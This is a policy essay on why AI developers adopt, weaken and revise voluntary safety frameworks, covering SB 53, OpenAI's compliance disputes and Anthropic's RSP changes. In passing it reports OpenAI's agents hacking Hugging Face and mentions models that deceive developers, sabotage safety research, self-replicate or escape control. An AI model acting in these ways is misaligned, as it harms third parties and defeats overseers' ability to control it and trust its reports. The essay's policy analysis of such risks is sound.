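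Suppose complying with a law would cost a company 100 and the law has a 0.4 chance of passing. The company would spend up to 40 on voluntary measures that removed the threat of the law. If the chance fell to 0.1, it would spend no more than 10, even though its activities would be just as dangerous.

A company would also spend less if the measures only made the law less likely. If the law would cost it 100 and the measures cut the chance of the law from 0.4 to 0.2, the company would spend at most 20 on them, or 25 if the money also counted towards complying with the law later. Companies that face the same threat can also leave the work to one another. If there are five and each one's efforts lower the chance by 0.08, a company deciding alone would spend at most 8.

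Maxwell and his colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases.

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), added a regulator who bargains with the firm while a law remains possible. In a simple version, the firm provides a share x of the protection that the law would require, at a cost of 100x², because the early improvements are the cheapest. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, refusing to agree has an expected cost of 40, so the firm will accept any share up to about 63%. Waiting for the law would yield 40% of the protection on average, so a regulator who cares only about protection will accept any share above that. The agreed share will therefore be between 40% and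 63%, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of the law falls to 10%, the range drops to between 10% and 32%.

### When the threat fades and returns

If safety frameworks work this way, developers should weaken them when regulation looks unlikely and strengthen them when it looks likely. The record since 2024 roughly fits. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and gave as one reason that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. However, it also gave non-political reasons, and a milder California law had just taken effect.

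The threat of government action returned after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states pressing the company for answers. Florida's attorney general sought a court order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. In the same months, OpenAI paused some of its training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. But the attack also gave developers a reason to fear their own models, so we can't tell from the timing whether they were responding to that fear or to pressure from governments.

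The theory is less able to explain why some companies ask for regulation. Amodei wrote in June that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen its newer law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other companies' security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

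A company may support regulation because it is afraid of holding back alone and a law would bind its competitors too. It may also support a mild law to prevent a harsh one. If a harsh law would cost the company 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, its expected cost is 40, so the company gains by supporting a mild law that costs 20 and prevents the harsh one. A company's support for regulation is therefore better evidence of its sincerity when the law it proposes would cost it more than the laws it could otherwise expect.

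### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, made the voluntary safety framework a legal requirement. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

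| Subject | What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | Review it at least once a year |
| Revisions | Publish the changed framework and a justification | Within 30 days of a material change |
| New models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | By the time of release |
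| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the same office | Within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how they manage them. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or breaches to the state's attorney general.

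A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to these duties. The fine alone wouldn't deter a company from a breach worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although the company could also lose customers and recruits if the violation were proven.

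Under SB 53, a developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can also weaken them, even to avoid breaking a promise, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law does not require anyone to approve the change or judge the reasons, and a developer could act on a new version for up to 30 days before publishing it. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish each revision of its RSP by the day it takes effect.

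### The first alleged breach

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

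OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

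The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. An unclear promise can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its framework. In this case, a court would have to determine what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise.

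A penalty in this case could also discourage caution. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High anyway. If OpenAI had waited for better evidence before treating the model as High, the Midas Project would have had a weaker argument.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models used on a large scale inside the company. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

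California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His main claims, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, rest on laws much older than SB 53. He argues that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment (L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and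 strengthened its safeguards.

### Why a company might promise less

A law that penalizes broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer promises. Suppose a promise brings a developer 3 units of benefit through increased trust, and there is a 20% chance that the developer will fail to keep it even if it tries. If a failure does 5 units of harm through embarrassment, the promise has a net value of 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. If fines and lawsuits raise the harm to 20, the net value is 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1, and the developer drops the promise. The public can rely more on the promises that remain, but it loses some that developers would probably have kept.

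Anthropic lost little by finishing one round of evaluations three days late. If a developer had put the same deadline in its SB 53 framework, missing it could be a violation, although a judge would take the severity into account. The law's good-faith exception covers mistaken statements, not failures to follow the framework. The developer would be reluctant to report the lapse, but falsely claiming to have met the deadline could be a second violation.

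Bonta's lawsuit adds to this pressure, because a company that had said less publicly about safety would have given him less evidence of deception. But SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each of the ten subjects, and recruits and customers may still reward companies that promise more.

### One document for the law, another for everyone else

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to regulation by writing a separate document to meet legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the RSP as its voluntary framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

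Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important instead of covering every legal obligation. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, which are much larger than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. OpenAI makes a similar point about definitions, and adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal limits on computing power. These are good reasons for a separate document. A single one would have to satisfy both California and Brussels, and a company might hesitate to try new ideas in it.

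The arrangement also affects which promises a regulator can enforce. For biological and chemical weapons, the top two risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework's section on safety mitigations doesn't repeat that promise, though it does commit OpenAI to not deploying a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

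If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking the promise to halt would not by itself violate the duty to comply. A complaint like the Midas Project's, which relied on the Preparedness Framework, would also be harder to bring. OpenAI could still be liable if it falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 prohibits a developer's misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Openly weakening that document would not by itself make OpenAI liable.

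Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". That is a serious problem for lawmakers who hoped to give the existing frameworks legal force. But requiring companies to use a single document might not solve it, since their lawyers could cut the more ambitious promises from that document.

### The ratchet effect

A company may also hide how much it could do, to avoid being held to a higher standard later. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and the classic example is a Soviet factory that beat its production target and got a higher one the next year. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole studied a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is. The planner sets new terms for the second period after seeing the firm's output in the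 first, so a productive firm has a reason to produce less at first and get easier terms.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole examined the problem further in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988). Their regulator can offer any contract for the current period, but it can't promise to ignore what it learns. To persuade an efficient firm to reveal its efficiency, the regulator has to pay in advance for the profits the firm will lose later. If that payment is large enough, an inefficient firm may take it too and then leave. Laffont and Tirole found that when firms can have any level of efficiency within a range, the regulator can't get them all to reveal their efficiency at the start.

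An AI developer could face the same incentive over safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard costs 2 with each generation of models and earns the developer 3 in trust the first time, because nobody else has it. If the developer can drop the safeguard after one generation, it gains 1. If the regulator instead makes it compulsory for three more generations, the developer nets 3 − 4 × 2 = −5, so it would do better to claim that the safeguard wasn't feasible. SB 53 could have a mild version of this effect, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

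But a compulsory safeguard also binds competitors. If slowing them down is worth 3 to the developer in each of the three later generations, its total rises from −5 to 4, so it gains by showing the regulator that the safeguard is feasible. Developers that can adopt a safeguard easily have a reason to publicise it and ask for a law, while those that would struggle to adopt it have a reason to call it impractical.

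Developers also have a reason to understate their models' capabilities, because a model that passes a threshold brings extra duties. A developer may test half-heartedly or interpret the results in its own favor. Penalties for misleading investors discourage this. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of AI progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose this even though doing so could bring it closer to having to delay a model.

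In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed another remedy, in which the regulator bases each firm's terms on the performance of the other firms. A developer would then not face stricter requirements because its own safeguards were good. The scheme works badly if firms coordinate, and with only a handful of leading developers, they might all hold back on safeguards to keep their requirements from becoming stricter.

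### Regulators' own promises

A government can also announce a plan that it will later be tempted to abandon, as in Kydland and Prescott's example of the flood plain. Suppose a company can prepare for a new rule now at a cost of 10, or do nothing and lose 30 if the government enforces the rule on time. It will prepare only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one third. If few companies expect enforcement, few will prepare, and the government will have a good reason to postpone the rule. If they all expect enforcement, they will prepare, and the government can enforce it without much disruption.

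In 2026, the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, which is 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. These duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, not the safety frameworks of the most advanced developers, which come under separate rules that took effect in August 2025. The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed were late. Even so, companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so, and others may now be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

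In the United States, the federal government settled for a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord is legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it morally binding (NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company agrees to costly measures because it fears a law. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, so the signatories had little to fear from the federal government if the accord failed, though they had more reason to worry about the states.

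Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If each of six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping its commitments, the chance that all six would do so would be about 53%.

A regulator with legal powers can still lack the means to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI could finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted six. Two models would be released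 without a finished evaluation, and a developer that wanted to avoid evaluation could submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

### Voluntary promises with sanctions, and weak rules that backfire

The Anh Han and colleagues modelled developers who race one another and copy the most successful strategies in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). In their model, penalizing every developer that skips precautions can leave society worse off when the danger is small, because it slows beneficial progress. They also modelled a scheme between voluntary promises and compulsory rules, in which developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those who sign and then break it are penalized. This scheme gave good results in every kind of short race they considered.

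The scheme needs someone to detect breaches and impose penalties, and the White House accord has no one in that role. It also assumes that all signatories make the same promise. SB 53, by contrast, requires each large developer to make a promise but lets it choose much of the content.

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak safety rule can make AI less safe than no rule. In their model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, and both can invest in safety. Suppose that without regulation the creator provides 3 units of safety and the other company adds 2, for a total of 5. A law then requires the adapted product to have at least 4. The creator can cut its contribution to 1, knowing that the other company must make up the difference,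 and the total falls to 4.

The danger arises when a weak rule applies only to the company that adapts the system. Laufer and colleagues also found that a stronger rule covering both companies can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to invest. This is an argument for regulating the developers of general-purpose models as well as the businesses that use them. The finding doesn't show that every weak rule on developers will backfire.

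### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry's self-regulation programme is much older than those of AI developers. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the main American chemical industry association later required its members to join Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects, but at first no outsider had to certify that they did.

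Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme improved its members' environmental performance in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined were already dirtier than the others. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is unlikely to work without explicit sanctions, since companies can benefit from its reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

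In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, after accounting for companies' choice of whether to join. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. But in a companion study the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

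The difference may arise because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, developers will be better at keeping promises that protect their own business, such as a promise to prevent the theft of their models, than those that mostly protect the public.

The threat of expulsion seems to affect which companies join self-regulation programmes. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes in four industries in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner ones.

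In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep it. This complicates the forestalling theory, because a threat may persuade a company to make a promise, but close monitoring seems to matter more for whether the company keeps it.

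### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law that would apply only to the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

| Principle | Under SB 53 | Under Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Published summaries at release, and regular summaries to the state on internal use | An assessment each time a developer begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally |
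| Testing | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and regulators can block its release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Not required | Required at every leading developer, on the model of bank supervision |
| Limit on self-improvement | None | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, except for safety work |
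| Pacing | The developer sets its own thresholds | A qualified agency sets thresholds, and regulators can block models that pass them without matching safety improvements |

The largest change is that an agency would set the thresholds, so a developer could no longer avoid a duty by promising less or by putting its stricter promises in a voluntary document. The power to block a model would also deter developers much more than a $1 million fine, because a developer that broke the rules would lose the benefit of breaking them.

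Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. That would preserve an incentive to do more than the law requires. Mowshowitz agrees, but is less sure about the risk assessments and tests. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant developer couldn't easily game, and points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests may change little. The power to block models partly addresses his doubts if regulators are willing to use it.

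The proposal would do less about the ratchet effect. A developer would have even more reason to make a model look less capable if a high score could stop its training. Evaluators with good access could make this harder. Developers might also exploit the wording of the rules. Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds, but suppose the waiting period applied only to a model at least 20% better than the last one. A developer could make five models, each 4% better than the one before, and end up almost 22% ahead without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that had completed the waiting period would prevent this.

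*Iron Makes Iron* objects to broad limits on using AI to improve AI. It supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but argues that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to policies that restrict a long-standing and useful practice and hold back fields such as medicine. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this objection because it covers only much more capable models and exempts safety work, but it would still delay ordinary research in which people stay in charge.

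The proposal depends heavily on the regulator's credibility. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a slow agency would let models through. An agency with the power to block models could make developers wait, but companies and politicians would then press it to hurry. The agency would be most valuable, and face the most pressure to give way, when it had to stop a model worth billions of dollars. Clear thresholds and enough staff would help it resist that pressure.

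Amodei has moved towards supporting a stricter law since the summer. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that a federal law override state law only on the safety functions it covered, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which a company would not want if it supported regulation only to escape stricter state laws.

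Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's response to Amodei that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. The bill might help Amodei's proposal even if it has little chance of passing. If other developers thought a ban would cost them 1,000 units and had a 5% chance of passing, their expected loss would be 50 units, so they would accept a law costing up to that much if it removed the threat of a ban.

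Anthropic has adopted parts of the proposal on its own. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise them over time. Calling them experiments lets Anthropic try a burdensome safeguard without promising to keep it, which weakens the ratchet effect and leaves the company free to stop if its competitors don't follow.

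## Safety plans that change when warning signs appear

A developer that expects to revise its safety policy can decide in advance what would prompt a revision. Governments and armies have long planned this way when they couldn't forecast the future. They monitor an indicator, called a signpost, such as the sea level, and prepare a change of plan for when it reaches a set value, called the trigger.

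These methods are meant for deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes define it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) as a situation where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible futures are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. A developer guessing how its rivals will react to a pause is in roughly this position.

### Three planning methods

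James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. Planners start with an existing plan and list everything it takes for granted, including what nobody wrote down. They then judge whether the plan would fail if an assumption were false, and whether anything could plausibly make that assumption false during the plan's lifetime. For each assumption that is both essential and vulnerable, they choose signposts (warning signs that the assumption may be failing), actions that might keep it true, and actions that prepare for its failure. The method needs no probabilities or computer model, but it can't help with an assumption that nobody thinks of.

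Lempert, Popper and Bankes's Robust Decision Making needs a computer model, several candidate plans, a list of uncertain quantities and a measure of success. Analysts run every plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and calculate its regret in each one:

regret = result of the best plan for that future − result of this plan.

Analysts look for the conditions in which a promising plan has high regret, change the plan to address them, and run the model again. They end up with a plan that does reasonably well in most futures and a description of the futures in which it would still fail.

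This example illustrates regret with invented scores for how well each plan turns out for a developer. The regret is in brackets.

| Plan | Rivals slow down | Rivals keep their speed | Rivals speed up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Never delay | 5 (5) | 7 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Delay, but change course at a trigger | 8 (2) | 6 (1) | 4 (1) | 2 |

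The adaptive plan never does much worse than the best plan, though it isn't the best in any future. A developer that was 80% sure its rivals would slow down, and gave the other two futures 10% each, would do better to always delay, which averages 8.6 compared with 7.4 for the adaptive plan. Comparing plans by regret is useful when nobody can justify a probability like 80%.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, focused on the order of decisions. Planners begin with objectives, scenarios and a list of possible measures, and estimate when each measure would stop being good enough. A dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, which could happen in 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another. The planners then combine the measures into alternative routes and draw them like a metro map, marking where they could switch between routes.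 The finished plan sets out what to do now, which later options to keep open, and which signposts and triggers to watch. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, stress that an early choice can make later ones harder or impossible.

Planners can combine the methods. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) tried two of them on the same problem in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*. They found that Robust Decision Making was good at showing when a plan would fail but leaves many choices to the analyst, and that pathways were good at arranging the response over time. In *Developing dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2015) used a computer to search for promising pathways in a hypothetical water-management case.

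### Water in the Netherlands

Haasnoot and her colleagues illustrated pathways with the Rhine delta, and the Dutch government's Delta Programme has used a similar approach on a large scale. One of its problems was the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake that will no longer drain into the sea by itself as the sea rises. In 2008 a government commission recommended letting the lake rise by up to 1.5 metres, which would have meant rebuilding dikes and harbours all around it.

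In 2014 the government chose a more gradual plan, which was to add pumps to keep the average winter level where it was until at least 2050 and leave open a rise of up to 30 centimetres after that. It also allowed the summer level to vary, which makes about 20 centimetres of extra fresh water available in dry periods. The government reviews the programme every six years. In 2019 it started a research programme on sea level, after new studies suggested that the Antarctic ice sheet might melt faster than expected, but the first six-yearly review found no need to change the main strategies.

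So far, the approach has let the Dutch postpone an expensive and nearly irreversible decision while they learn more. It will take decades to find out whether raising the lake early would have been better. The Dutch have barely begun the harder part of the plan, which is making a large and unpopular change when a trigger is reached.

### A small plan for an AI developer

Suppose developer A is five months ahead of its closest rival and plans to spend two months longer than its rivals on the safeguards for each new model. Its plan depends on two assumptions about rivals and one about regulators.

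| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays at least two months ahead | An outside evaluator's monthly estimate of A's lead | The estimate falls to four months | Move a prearranged group of staff from products to safeguards, so that the extra work takes one month instead of two |
| Rivals' models refuse to help make biological weapons | How often outside testers get round a rival's screening | More than 20% of attempts, two months in a row | Offer that rival A's own screening software and inform regulators; keep A's safeguards as they are |
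| By 2028, the law will require outside testing before release | Progress of a bill in Congress | Neither chamber has passed one by July 1, 2027 | Sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator hold back A's releases for up to 60 days |

The trigger for A's lead has to be well above two months, because A needs time to react. Suppose the rival can gain half a month on A every month, A takes a month to notice, and moving the staff takes another three months. The trigger should then be 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 4 months. If A waited until its lead was three months, the lead could fall to one month before the extra staff made any difference.

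None of the prepared actions weakens A's safeguards. A plan to weaken them when a rival caught up would be easier to carry out, but it would be closer to the conditional clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have written.

### Rivals who read the plan

Planners developed these methods mainly for things like sea level, which isn't affected by publishing a trigger. A rival, however, can read A's plan and use it in at least three ways.

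A rival can stay just under the trigger. If A acts only when testers get round the rival's screening more than 20% of the time, the rival can save money by letting them succeed 19% of the time. A rival that wants A to move staff away from product work could also set off the trigger on purpose, by publicising an exaggerated test result that makes A's lead look smaller than it is. Or a rival can hide its progress by keeping its best model inside the company. A might then believe its lead was five months when it was only one.

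A could use several indicators so that a rival can't control the result by manipulating just one. Suppose A watches three independent signs of the same change. Each gives a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time.

| A acts when | False alarms | Real changes noticed | Signs a rival must fake to set it off | Signs a rival must hide to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
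| Any one sign appears | 27% | 99% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two appear | 3% | 90% | 2 | 2 |
| All three appear | 0.1% | 51% | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two signs is a reasonable compromise here, but no rule is both hard to trigger and hard to evade. The plan also becomes harder for outsiders to follow, and A has more room to argue that a borderline sign doesn't count.

Another remedy is to keep the trigger secret. Suppose an evaluator picks a random value between 10% and 20% for the screening test and tells nobody. Suppose also that a rival gains 1 for every percentage point by which it loosens its screening. Each point above 10% now raises its chance of setting off the trigger by 10 percentage points. If the rival would lose 15 from A's response, it gains 1 per point but loses 1.5 on average, so it stays at 10%. With a public trigger, it would have gone almost to 20%. If it would lose only 8 from A's response,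 its average loss is 0.8 per point, and it loosens its screening anyway.

Secrecy also means the public can't tell whether A acted when it was supposed to. A could limit this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the number, which hides the number but lets anyone check later that A didn't change it. A would have to add some random text to the number before hashing it, or a rival could find the number by trying every likely one. The public would still have to wait until A revealed the trigger, and A would then need a new one.

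A could also let an independent judge decide whether the assumption has failed. A judge can recognise a trick that a test based on a fixed number would miss, but may have to rely on confidential evidence, and the public would then have to trust the judge.

### When Anthropic's trigger fired

The developer may also have a reason to avoid its own trigger. Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the RSP's threshold for automated research, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. On November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

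*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the report and the decision are compatible, because the report is about a single model and the decision is about where the company's research is heading. A trigger based on a forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

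METR, an independent reviewer, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing information, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

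Anthropic also met its trigger before it had finished preparing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, Anthropic wrote that AI might automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it declared the threshold met in November, several goals were still open. It had until January 1, 2027, to collect the records of all its critical AI development and have AI check them for threats, and until July 1 to complete a broad programme of security improvements. Developer A avoided this problem by setting its trigger at four months instead of two.

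Anthropic's most visible act of caution that autumn was delaying its next model, but this probably wasn't a response to this trigger, since the company had already told investors in October about a delay. A developer can be careful without following a prepared plan, but others can't predict that kind of caution or hold the company to it.

### Corrections and retreats

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in early December. Some revisions fixed mistakes and others gave something up, and a simple test can separate them.

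If a revision lets the company do less or reveal less, the test is why the company made it. The revision is a correction if the old rule misjudged a danger or measured the wrong thing, and a retreat, though possibly a sensible one, if the old rule had become too difficult or costly to follow.

| Version | What became looser | Anthropic's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first chosen, the ability isn't dangerous enough | Correction |
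| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests | Teams had to rush, and nobody could predict a precise margin | Retreat |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels | Correction |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the danger | Correction |
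| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Rivals might not pause, and one company can't build the strongest protections alone | Retreat |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A doubling of researchers' productivity doesn't count as a doubling of progress | The old wording was ambiguous | Correction |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews | | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Possibly the threshold for novel weapons | The new wording fits the danger better | Correction |
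| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated research excludes cases where overall progress isn't speeding up | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement | Correction |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Most staff see Risk Reports with light redactions | Some evidence is too sensitive to share in a growing company | Unclear |

Several versions made the policy stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 and one for helping state weapons programmes in version 2.1. In version 3.4 it added a requirement to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report.

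By this test, version 3.0 was by far the largest retreat. It weakened what Anthropic said it would do in future, but GovAI notes that the rewrite didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

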